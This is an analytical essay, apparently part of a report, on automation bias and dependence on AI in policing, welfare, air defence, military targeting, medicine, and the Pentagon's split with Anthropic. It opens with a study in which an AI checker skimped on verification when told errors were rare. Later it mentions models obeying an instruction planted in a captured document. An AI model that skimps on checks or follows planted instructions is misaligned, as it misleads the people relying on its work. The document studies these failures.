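An AI checker can also check less thoroughly when told that errors are rare. Lijo had a model check briefs containing nine figures each against company filings. When Lijo gave it the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was a tenth of that, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs.

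## Decisions that went wrong when people relied on a machine

Researchers can isolate automation bias in a laboratory because they know which advice is wrong and can compare people who received it with people who didn't, but investigators of a real disaster have to work backwards from the harm. Attributing a disaster to automation bias can also be convenient, because the blame falls on the person at the screen rather than on those who wrote the rules or set the deadline.

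A useful test for automation bias is to imagine that a human colleague had supplied the same wrong information. If people would still have missed the error, the cause was probably poor checking rather than deference to computers. Automation bias is a better explanation when someone had evidence against the output and time to use it, but trusted the computer anyway.

### An invented football match in a police report

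On October 16, 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, recommended that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv get no tickets for a match at Aston Villa on November 6. Such groups, which include the council and the police, advise on crowd safety. West Midlands Police had pressed for the ban, largely because of disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

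The police gave the group some false information. A written report for its meeting on October 24 stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK was against West Ham on November 9, 2023. West Ham did play that evening, but against the Greek club Olympiacos. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the home secretary, the chief inspector of constabulary traces the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot (Cooke, 2026). One police interviewee called it "an AI hallucination".

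Several people could have caught the error by checking West Ham's fixture list. A staff member researched the material, a commander wrote the report, senior officers approved it and the advisory group read it. But Cooke found that some of the material had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing the report.

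The use of Copilot was also unauthorised, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), and staff didn't initially disclose it to the chief constable, Craig Guildford. Guildford told the committee in December that the match came from "social media scraping". In January he said that it came from a Google search and that the force didn't use AI. He corrected this in writing six days later.

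The order of events limits how much the invented match can explain:

| Date in 2025 | What the police gave the group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| October 7 | Spoken briefing | Largely accurate |
| October 10 | Letter giving reasons for a ban | Exaggerated claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search |
| October 16 | Spoken briefing, after which the group recommended the ban | Didn't repeat the letter's errors |
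| October 24 | Written report for a second look at the decision | Repeated the errors and added the invented match |

The group was told about the match eight days after its original decision, so the match can't have caused that decision. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) says the October 24 briefing "underpinned" the ban, but that can only be true of the group's later decision to keep it. The AI-derived claims in the October 10 letter could have mattered more because they came before the original decision. The group's chair had asked for a clearer rationale, which the letter provided.

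Cooke thinks senior officers accepted the false match because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias doesn't explain their mistake, because they apparently thought the match came from ordinary police research. Cooke's list of eight inaccuracies in the report supports his explanation. He links only the West Ham match to AI, but most of the others made Maccabi's fans look more dangerous than they were.

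For example, the report stated that the fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report also stated that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, which Guildford later called a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders said the number was 1,200. The same officers would probably have been just as likely to miss an invented match if a human researcher had made it up.

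The person who ran the search is more likely to have shown automation bias. The IOPC is investigating an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings.

The ban may still have been right. Cooke accepts that the match was high-risk, and the police had intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves". But the Home Affairs Committee found that the force had played down that threat and concentrated on the visiting fans. The force had also failed to consult Birmingham's Jewish community before recommending the ban, which badly damaged relations.

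The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said in January 2026 that she had lost confidence in Guildford, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). By August he had left his post, and the IOPC was investigating him and four others. The force suspended Copilot and had not restored it as of March, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026).

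In its final report, the inspectorate wants chief constables to put "robust quality assurance" around AI-assisted intelligence. It also wants members of safety groups to declare when they have used AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). A declaration would have helped here because the senior officers would have known which sentence to check, but it wouldn't have corrected people's own exaggerations.

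### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

Facial recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and searches a collection of photos for the most similar lists. The closest match may be an innocent person, especially if the culprit isn't in the collection. If the software matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a search of 10 million photos will produce about ten false matches. About one match in eleven is right if the culprit is also in the collection, and none are right otherwise.

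A detective who compares the two faces is making a weak check on a facial recognition match. The software has picked out, from millions of people, those who look most like the suspect, so the detective will see a strong resemblance whether or not the match is right. A witness who views the same person in a photo line-up has the same problem. Evidence of another kind, such as a phone record or a payslip for a shift on the day of the crime, is a much better check.

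In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, aged 50, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had linked her to a series of bank frauds there. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that she spent six months in detention.

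Fargo police at first said their detectives had used a tool from the state's intelligence centre. The images had actually come from police in neighbouring West Fargo, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*. West Fargo had bought Clearview AI, a commercial service that searches billions of photos gathered from the internet. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said in March 2026 that his department's leaders hadn't known about the purchase and wouldn't have allowed detectives to use the service.

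Zibolski also said that detectives had wrongly assumed the AI report came with enough supporting evidence. Nobody had sent the surveillance photos to the state centre. When Zibolski discovered this, he sent them himself and told reporters that the detectives should have used the state database from the start, according to MPR News (2026).

A prosecutor and a judge could then have stopped the arrest, but according to FindLaw, the county prosecutor's office applied for the warrant and a judge found probable cause. FindLaw attributes the length of Lipps's detention to her attempt to contest extradition to North Dakota. The false match may explain why she became a suspect, but much of the harm came from a legal process that takes months to move a prisoner between states.

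Automation bias probably played a part, because detectives in a fraud inquiry have time to ask where a suspect was on the day. The chief's account suggests that they also trusted other people's checking. West Fargo may have regarded the match as a lead, but it had become an identification by the time it reached a judge. KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) quotes him blaming "a lack of knowledge or maybe an oversight" and ruling out malice based on what he had seen so far.

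A federal court may yet test that account, because Lipps sued the city and a detective in September, Ratanpal (2026) reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*. She is seeking $10 million. By December 2 the city had asked a judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

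Fargo's temporary rules of March 2026 allow only criminal investigators to use facial recognition, and only after a commander has approved the case. Searches must go through state or federal bodies rather than another department's software, and the commander tracks every request, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). The rules don't address how much other evidence an arrest needs.

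The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a fuller policy, adds training and a monthly review of searches and case outcomes. Recording outcomes could show the department how often its matches are wrong.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false facial recognition match. The city's 2024 settlement with him bars arrests based only on a facial recognition result, or only on such a result followed by a photo line-up. The second ban addresses the risk that a witness will pick out an innocent person whom the software selected for looking like the suspect.

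In some other cases, police are accused of hiding evidence, which is misconduct rather than automation bias. Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, is suing over his arrest for a crime in a city he had never visited. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)'s *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) alleges that police concealed evidence that he couldn't have committed the crime. The ACLU represents Dillon, so this is one side's account.

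The software had given Dillon's photo a 93% similarity score, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The score measures how alike two images are, but an officer could easily read it as a 93% chance of guilt. In a large enough collection of photos, many innocent people will score highly.

The ACLU of Georgia describes a woman who spent six months in jail after police in Maryland relied on a false facial recognition match without telling the court. It counts hers as the fourteenth such wrongful arrest in the United States. Another victim, Randal Reid, spent nearly a week in jail and received $200,000, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

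The count of fourteen is a minimum because it leaves out anyone whose lawyer never learns about the software. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of searches. Many matches are presumably right, and a department that ignored them all would lose real leads.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, both government programs, did far more damage with much simpler technology. They applied fixed rules that people had written, and neither was AI in the modern sense.

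The Australian government used Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to find people who had been overpaid welfare. Benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The year's income is A$13,000, or an average of A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the calculation gives an overpayment of:

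13 × 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$2,600

The student earned nothing while on the benefit, so owes nothing. The computer's arithmetic is correct, so checking it wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

Before Robodebt, staff normally asked employers for payroll records when the figures didn't agree. Under the scheme, recipients had to explain the discrepancy themselves, sometimes with payslips from years before. If they didn't reply or had lost the payslips, the government could base the debt on their average income.

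Australia's royal commission on the scheme found in 2023 that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way wouldn't comply with the law. Tribunal members later overturned individual debts for the same reason, but the scheme continued. The government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019.

In a 2021 judgment approving a class action settlement, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The royal commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after learning of their debts. The government refunded the money, paid A$112 million in compensation and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

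Bad policy explains Robodebt much better than automation bias does. The software did what officials had designed it to do, and some of them knew about the legal problem before the scheme started. Automation mattered because it removed the staff who used to contact employers and let the government send unlawful demands on a scale those staff could never have matched by hand.

MiDAS began handling Michigan's unemployment claims in October 2013. It looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, and sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which the person hadn't worked. It then sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using. Failing to answer could lead to an automatic finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

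The state later reviewed the fraud findings from the system's first two years:

| How the agency had reached its finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The first row can't be automation bias, because the agency had removed the human check and no official made a judgment. Automation bias is possible in the second row, where employees took part in roughly 10,000 false findings. They may have deferred to the software, but they may also have lacked the records they needed or followed a rule that treated a failure to respond as guilt. The table doesn't prove that human involvement halved the error rate, because the two groups of cases could also have differed in difficulty.

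Michigan stopped using software alone to make fraud findings in 2015. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state agreed that year to pay $20 million.

Britain's Post Office scandal fits the idea of automation bias more closely. Faulty accounting software showed money missing from local branches, and 736 of the people who ran them were wrongly prosecuted. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, point out that officials preferred to believe that hundreds of these people were thieves, despite substantial evidence of a software fault. Even in this case, one researcher they quote blames a "gross failure of management".

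### The Patriot shootdowns and the USS Vincennes

The benefit agencies could have taken weeks over each decision, but air-defence crews may have less than a minute, so they have to learn in training how much to trust the machine. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS can both track aircraft, classify them and launch missiles with or without a human command. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the two services used these systems.

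In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first aircraft was a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait on March 23, and both men aboard died. According to the British Ministry of Defence's account of its inquiry, the Patriot system classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

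The inquiry found several causes. The battery's criteria for recognising such missiles covered weapons from all over the world, and narrower criteria based on Iraq's weapons would have been safer. The battery lacked some of the codes for identifying friendly aircraft, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. If the battery's crew had waited to fire, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

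The crew's training had prepared them to fire. US Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics described the training as "rote drills". Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the wrong target. They quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

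This is the strongest example of automation bias among these cases, because people with the power to stop an attack accepted a false classification. But the army had taught them to accept the system's classifications, and they had little evidence against this one because the codes were missing and the plane was silent. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that several human and technical failures had combined. It called for more operator control of the Patriot, with new software, displays and training to support it.

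Navy operators had control of the AEGIS combat system on the cruiser USS Vincennes when the ship shot down an Iranian airliner on July 3, 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. AEGIS showed the plane climbing after take-off and picked up its civilian identification signal. But crew members reported a military aircraft descending towards the ship, and the captain fired about seven minutes after the plane took off.

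The crew had reason to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. The navy's inquiry concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role in the crew mistaking what they saw for an attack.

In their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, and write that the crew "rejected" the system's output. The 2024 comparison of the two weapons says more cautiously that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". The second description fits the inquiry better, because there is little sign that the officers read the altitude correctly and decided not to believe it.

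The equipment also contributed. An operator reported a signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but it may have come from another aircraft on the ground because the identification equipment was still pointed at the airport. The large displays the captain was watching didn't show whether a plane was climbing or descending. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended that the navy look into adding this information.

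Telling the Patriot crew to be more sceptical of their system might have saved the Tornado, but the same advice could have made the Vincennes crew even less likely to trust the correct altitude. A better display and a few more seconds to compare readings would have helped either crew.

### Maven and the first day of the Iran campaign

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on February 28, 2026. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Claude through the Maven platform to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that number of targets in a day is ten times what was possible before Maven.

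If k separate teams had spent the whole day reviewing n targets, the average time for each target would have been:

t = 86,400 × k / n seconds

To review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a single review chain would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten chains working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes per target, and 21 chains would have had about half an hour. The Pentagon hasn't published how many chains there were, how long they spent on each target or how many recommendations they rejected.

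The calculation also assumes that all the reviewing took place that day, which is doubtful. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that US forces were working from a long-standing Central Command target list. Analysts and lawyers may have examined many of those sites months or years earlier. "Generating" a target could therefore mean finding a new one or pulling an old one from the list and matching it with a weapon. Nobody outside the military can tell how many of the 1,000 fell into each group.

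An old list saves time on the day but creates a different danger, because buildings change use. On that first day, a strike destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The building had previously been part of a military complex, according to media reports cited by Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report that US investigators had found the United States responsible.

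That history suggests, but doesn't prove, that out-of-date information was the cause. If a database still listed the school as a military building, Maven could have ranked it highly, and an officer who checked the recommendation against the same database would have found that the two matched. Only newer evidence, such as a recent satellite image of children in the yard, would have exposed the mistake. It isn't publicly known whether Maven recommended the building or what its reviewers looked at.

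The US military made this kind of mistake without AI in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had misidentified the building, and the maps and databases that should have revealed the error still showed the embassy at its old address.

Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that some experts fear review of Maven's targets has become a rubber stamp. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns more generally of armed forces giving up human consideration for speed. Kane and Chaudhry argue that language models encourage people to defer to them by producing articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. These concerns are reasonable, but they aren't evidence of how officers behaved on February 28.

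Maven could also improve review. According to the study of West Point cadets, a US Army corps used it before 2026 to match, with about 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Officers who no longer spend hours collecting information could use that time to check it. Whether they did so in Iran depends on what their commanders wanted. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance with Al-Monitor.

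The pressure for speed has since increased. US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, so most days were much slower than the first. But Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Maven that puts its later capacity at 5,000 targets a day, which would leave each of ten review chains less than three minutes per target. They also note that the June directive on faster adoption, NSPM-11, calls for new models to be in use within about a month. It doesn't name an office to make sure the models are reliable.

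### The dispute over Lavender

There is also testimony about review times from Israel's use of AI in Gaza, but the accounts conflict. Lavender is an Israeli military system that uses surveillance data to identify people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the war's early weeks.

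One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the report, the army had manually checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. It then allowed officers to adopt the lists without checking the intelligence behind them. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 would have been wrong.

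The Israeli military denied this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers were allowed to attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the claim about seconds, calling it "likely incorrect" in a footnote to the cadet study that relies on later reporting by the Washington Post. In their view, the military's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

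Both sides may be partly right, because approving a name is only one step towards a strike. Someone also has to locate the person, choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians the strike would kill. An officer could spend 20 seconds on the name while the whole process took hours. Practices may also have varied between units and changed during the war. The officers spoke anonymously and saw only their own part of the work, while the military has an interest in describing its checks as thorough. Time-stamped logs would settle much of the dispute, but the military hasn't released them.

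Even the 20-second account describes a policy more than a bias. If commanders accepted a 10% error rate and told officers they needn't look at the evidence, an officer who approved a name quickly was following instructions. The experiment in which Israeli personnel showed strong algorithm aversion is consistent with this, since soldiers who would hesitate on their own may still obey an order. Warning officers about automation bias would have changed little unless their commanders had also given them the evidence, time and authority to reject a name.

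## Loss of skill and dependence on one supplier

An officer who approves names without reading the intelligence behind them also gets no practice at reading it. That may do no visible harm while the software works. If the software fails, or the organisation loses access to it in a contract dispute, the organisation needs people who can do the job unaided or a second tool it has already tested.

### How checking replaces doing

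A linguist who translates a Persian letter from scratch has to decide what every ambiguous phrase means. Someone checking an AI translation gets through far more letters but makes fewer decisions about each, because they only have to notice errors, and a good model makes few.

Checking a translation still depends on knowledge gained by translating. A reviewer recognises a mistranslated idiom because they once had to work out what the idiom meant. As that knowledge fades, the reviewer catches fewer errors, even if they stay alert.

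An organisation can overlook a loss of skill for years because its experienced staff learned the job before the tool arrived. If a random 10% of staff leave each year and their replacements only ever check the tool's drafts, then after seven years more than half of the staff will never have done the work unaided (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%).

A skill is worth paying to keep if people need it to check the machine's work, or if the machine could become unavailable at a bad moment. Translating intercepted messages is worth keeping for both reasons. By contrast, few offices need anyone who is quick at long division, because calculators are almost never wrong and are easy to replace.

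### Doctors in Poland and Norway

The best-known measurement of this kind of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 and then did some examinations with it and some without, depending on the date.

Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. Zhou (2025) reviews these results in *Artificial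 Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

The study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which could have shown whether they did.

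The later group of patients also included more men, who were more likely to have adenomas. That should have raised the rate, so the change in patients doesn't easily explain the fall. It isn't clear how much the fall harmed patients, because the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 against 0.062).

Using the software probably still helps on average. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. If using AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points, and losing access to it lowers the rate by 6, a hospital will find adenomas in more patients than if it had never used AI, as long as the AI is available for more than 43% of examinations. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different studies. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that the trials may exaggerate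 the benefit, if exposure to AI had made doctors worse at finding adenomas without it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more:

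| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from the first in either group. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when Budzyń's team measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary.

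That explanation is plausible, because three months is a short time for specialists with an average of 28 years' experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. They could more easily have fallen into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something. In an earlier experiment, cited by Zhou and also by Pedersen and colleagues, doctors' eyes moved across the screen less when AI was helping them.

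The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a smaller lasting loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have relied on it very little. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a decline. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence on the loss of clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced, but the study lasted three years, long enough for ordinary practice to make up for a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later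 examinations than conventionally trained doctors. They studied only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the difference.

Even a temporary drop would matter to an intelligence agency, because it would come in the first days after the tool failed, when the backlog was growing and nobody was used to working without the tool.

### Groupthink in decisions on going to war

Some scholars of international security extend this concern to decisions about going to war, though they have not measured the effect. They argue that political leaders rely on analysts, who increasingly rely on software that recommends a conclusion. Analysts who seldom weigh raw reports themselves then become less able to say why a recommendation is wrong.

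Groupthink, the tendency of a close group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement, could make this worse. Someone who disagrees in a crisis meeting would have to dispute the software's output as well as their boss's view. The software could also be least reliable when leaders most need it, because wars are rare and an enemy's intentions may not resemble anything in its training data.

Leaders have persuaded themselves to enter disastrous wars without AI, and a model could help by explaining how a troop movement looks to the other side. Israeli personnel also showed strong algorithm aversion in a targeting experiment, which is evidence against the idea that officials will simply defer to AI. The effect on a group's decision largely depends on how a government uses the model. A single recommendation gives the group a position to unite behind, but a doubter gets some support if officials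 ask for the best case against the favoured option. The scholars propose training, role-playing exercises and an explicit duty to challenge the model.

It is also dangerous for several agencies to use the same model, because its mistakes can look like independent agreement. If three agencies' drafts repeat the model's false prediction of an invasion, the president may take them as three separate judgments.

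### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US military had to deal with losing Anthropic as a supplier. The company had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and its model Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ, an American radio station.

Anthropic wanted to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it didn't intend to use AI in those ways, but that suppliers had to allow "all lawful purposes". It gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to drop the restrictions, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might cancel the contract, force the company to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, or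 label it a "supply chain risk", which could shut it out of government work. Forcing Anthropic to supply Claude implies that the model is essential, which is hard to reconcile with labeling its maker too dangerous to use.

Each side had a reasonable case. The Pentagon said it wouldn't let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). A commander can't stop during an operation to ask whether a company would count something as surveillance, and voters can't remove a company's managers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the exceptions covered "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". A company may also reasonably refuse to supply something that the law allows. The two sides might have agreed on most actual uses, but they still had to settle who would decide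 borderline cases.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Shortly after the deadline, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label and said that no military contractor could do business with the company, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Janes reports that the formal letter followed on March 4. Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude. The bombing of Iran began the day after his order, and the military kept using Claude.

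OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the ban. Scientific American reports that it first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash inside and outside the company. If the Pentagon accepted those limits, it can't have objected to Anthropic only because the company set limits, although the two companies may have worded theirs differently.

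The Marine Corps had decided by March 20 not to use Claude in Maven. The Pentagon announced its agreements with eight other companies on May 1, and in June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had applied it under two laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but couldn't turn a contract dispute into a wider campaign against the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that her order permanently blocked the measures in that case. A week later a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic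 blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic.

The Pentagon won the second case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label. The court found "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The decision leaves Anthropic barred from military contracts (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

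Vincent reports that on September 10, Emil Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. His forecast doesn't establish that the rest moved on time.

### NSPM-11 and the supplier's off switch

The presidential memorandum NSPM-11, which Trump signed on June 5, calls for rapid adoption of models "from multiple vendors", according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) blames the Biden administration's policy for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". Under the memorandum, agencies must also ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on.

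A contract alone can't guarantee this, because suing a supplier takes far longer than a battle. Running a copy of the model on the government's own servers is better protection, provided the supplier has no remote access, but the supplier could still stop sending improvements or engineers. The ban on unapproved changes also helps because even a well-meant update can alter a model's errors and make earlier tests out of date. However, someone then has to approve urgent security fixes quickly.

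These rules wouldn't have prevented the disruption of 2026, because the government ended the arrangement, not Anthropic. Amodei said the company wanted a "smooth transition" if the talks failed. NSPM-11 makes this kind of loss more likely in one respect. It tells agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Agencies now have to plan for either the supplier or their own government withdrawing a tool.

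### The cost of replacing Claude

The move showed that the military could replace its main language model, but it took a long time. The six months Trump had allowed ended on August 27, and two weeks later about a tenth of the classified work still depended on Claude. The Reuters report carried by WDEZ quotes a warning that replacing it would be "a substantial cost".

An agency that switches to a new model has to test it as well as connect it to existing software. Instructions written for one model may work poorly with another, and the new model will make different mistakes, so the agency can't reuse the old error rates. To be 95% confident that a model is wrong less than 0.5% of the time on one task, testers need about 600 correct answers in a row. Testing 20 tasks would take about 12,000 answers. An expert checking 60 a day would need about 200 working days, and much longer if the model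 made mistakes.

Michael said the Pentagon was mistaken to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. He is right, but an agency that keeps three models ready has to test each one at the start and again after every major update. It could reasonably do this only for its most important tasks and accept a delay for the rest.

The circumstances were also unusually easy because Claude kept running while its replacements were being prepared. If Claude had stopped working on February 28, the military would have had to start an air campaign with tools it hadn't finished testing. The 90% figure measures how much work had moved to the new models, not whether they make fewer mistakes.

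### When several suppliers share the same errors

A second supplier protects well against an outage or a contract dispute, but much less well against wrong answers, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If two models are each wrong on 5% of items and their errors are as correlated as those Gorbett and colleagues measured for written answers, the second will be wrong on nearly 29% of the items the first gets wrong. Models share errors partly because developers train them on much of the same text.

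Different models can also fail together because they depend on the same systems. An out-of-date target database will cause errors in every model that uses it, and two companies' models may run in the same data centre, where one outage could stop both.

| What goes wrong | Does a second company's model help? |
|---|---|
| One supplier has an outage | Yes, if the second model runs on separate servers |
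| A contract ends suddenly | Yes, if officials have already approved and tested the second model |
| The shared database is out of date | No |
| A captured document contains a planted instruction | Sometimes, but many models may obey it |
| Staff can no longer do the work themselves | Only while the second model is available |

A different kind of tool is often a better backup than another chatbot. For example, most language models followed the planted instruction to use Japanese, but Google Translate did not. A linguist reading the original would have ignored it too.

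### What a fallback exercise should test

Naming a backup model in a plan is little evidence that staff could use it. An agency can test this by switching off the main model without warning, either during work where a delay would do no harm or during a replay of an old case. It should measure how long staff take to get accounts, permissions and documents working on the backup, then check the backup's output on cases with known answers.

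The next step is to switch off all the AI. With Maven, about 20 people in the Army corps matched the work of a targeting cell of more than 2,000. Using the old methods, those 20 could do roughly 1% as much. More practice wouldn't close that gap, so the corps would need to decide in advance which 1% of the work to do first and where it could borrow staff.

A third exercise should leave the AI running but give staff wrong answers. Everyone notices an outage, but a model that has started to misread one dialect still appears to work. The agency should record how long staff take to notice the errors, and whether whoever notices first has the authority to stop using the tool.

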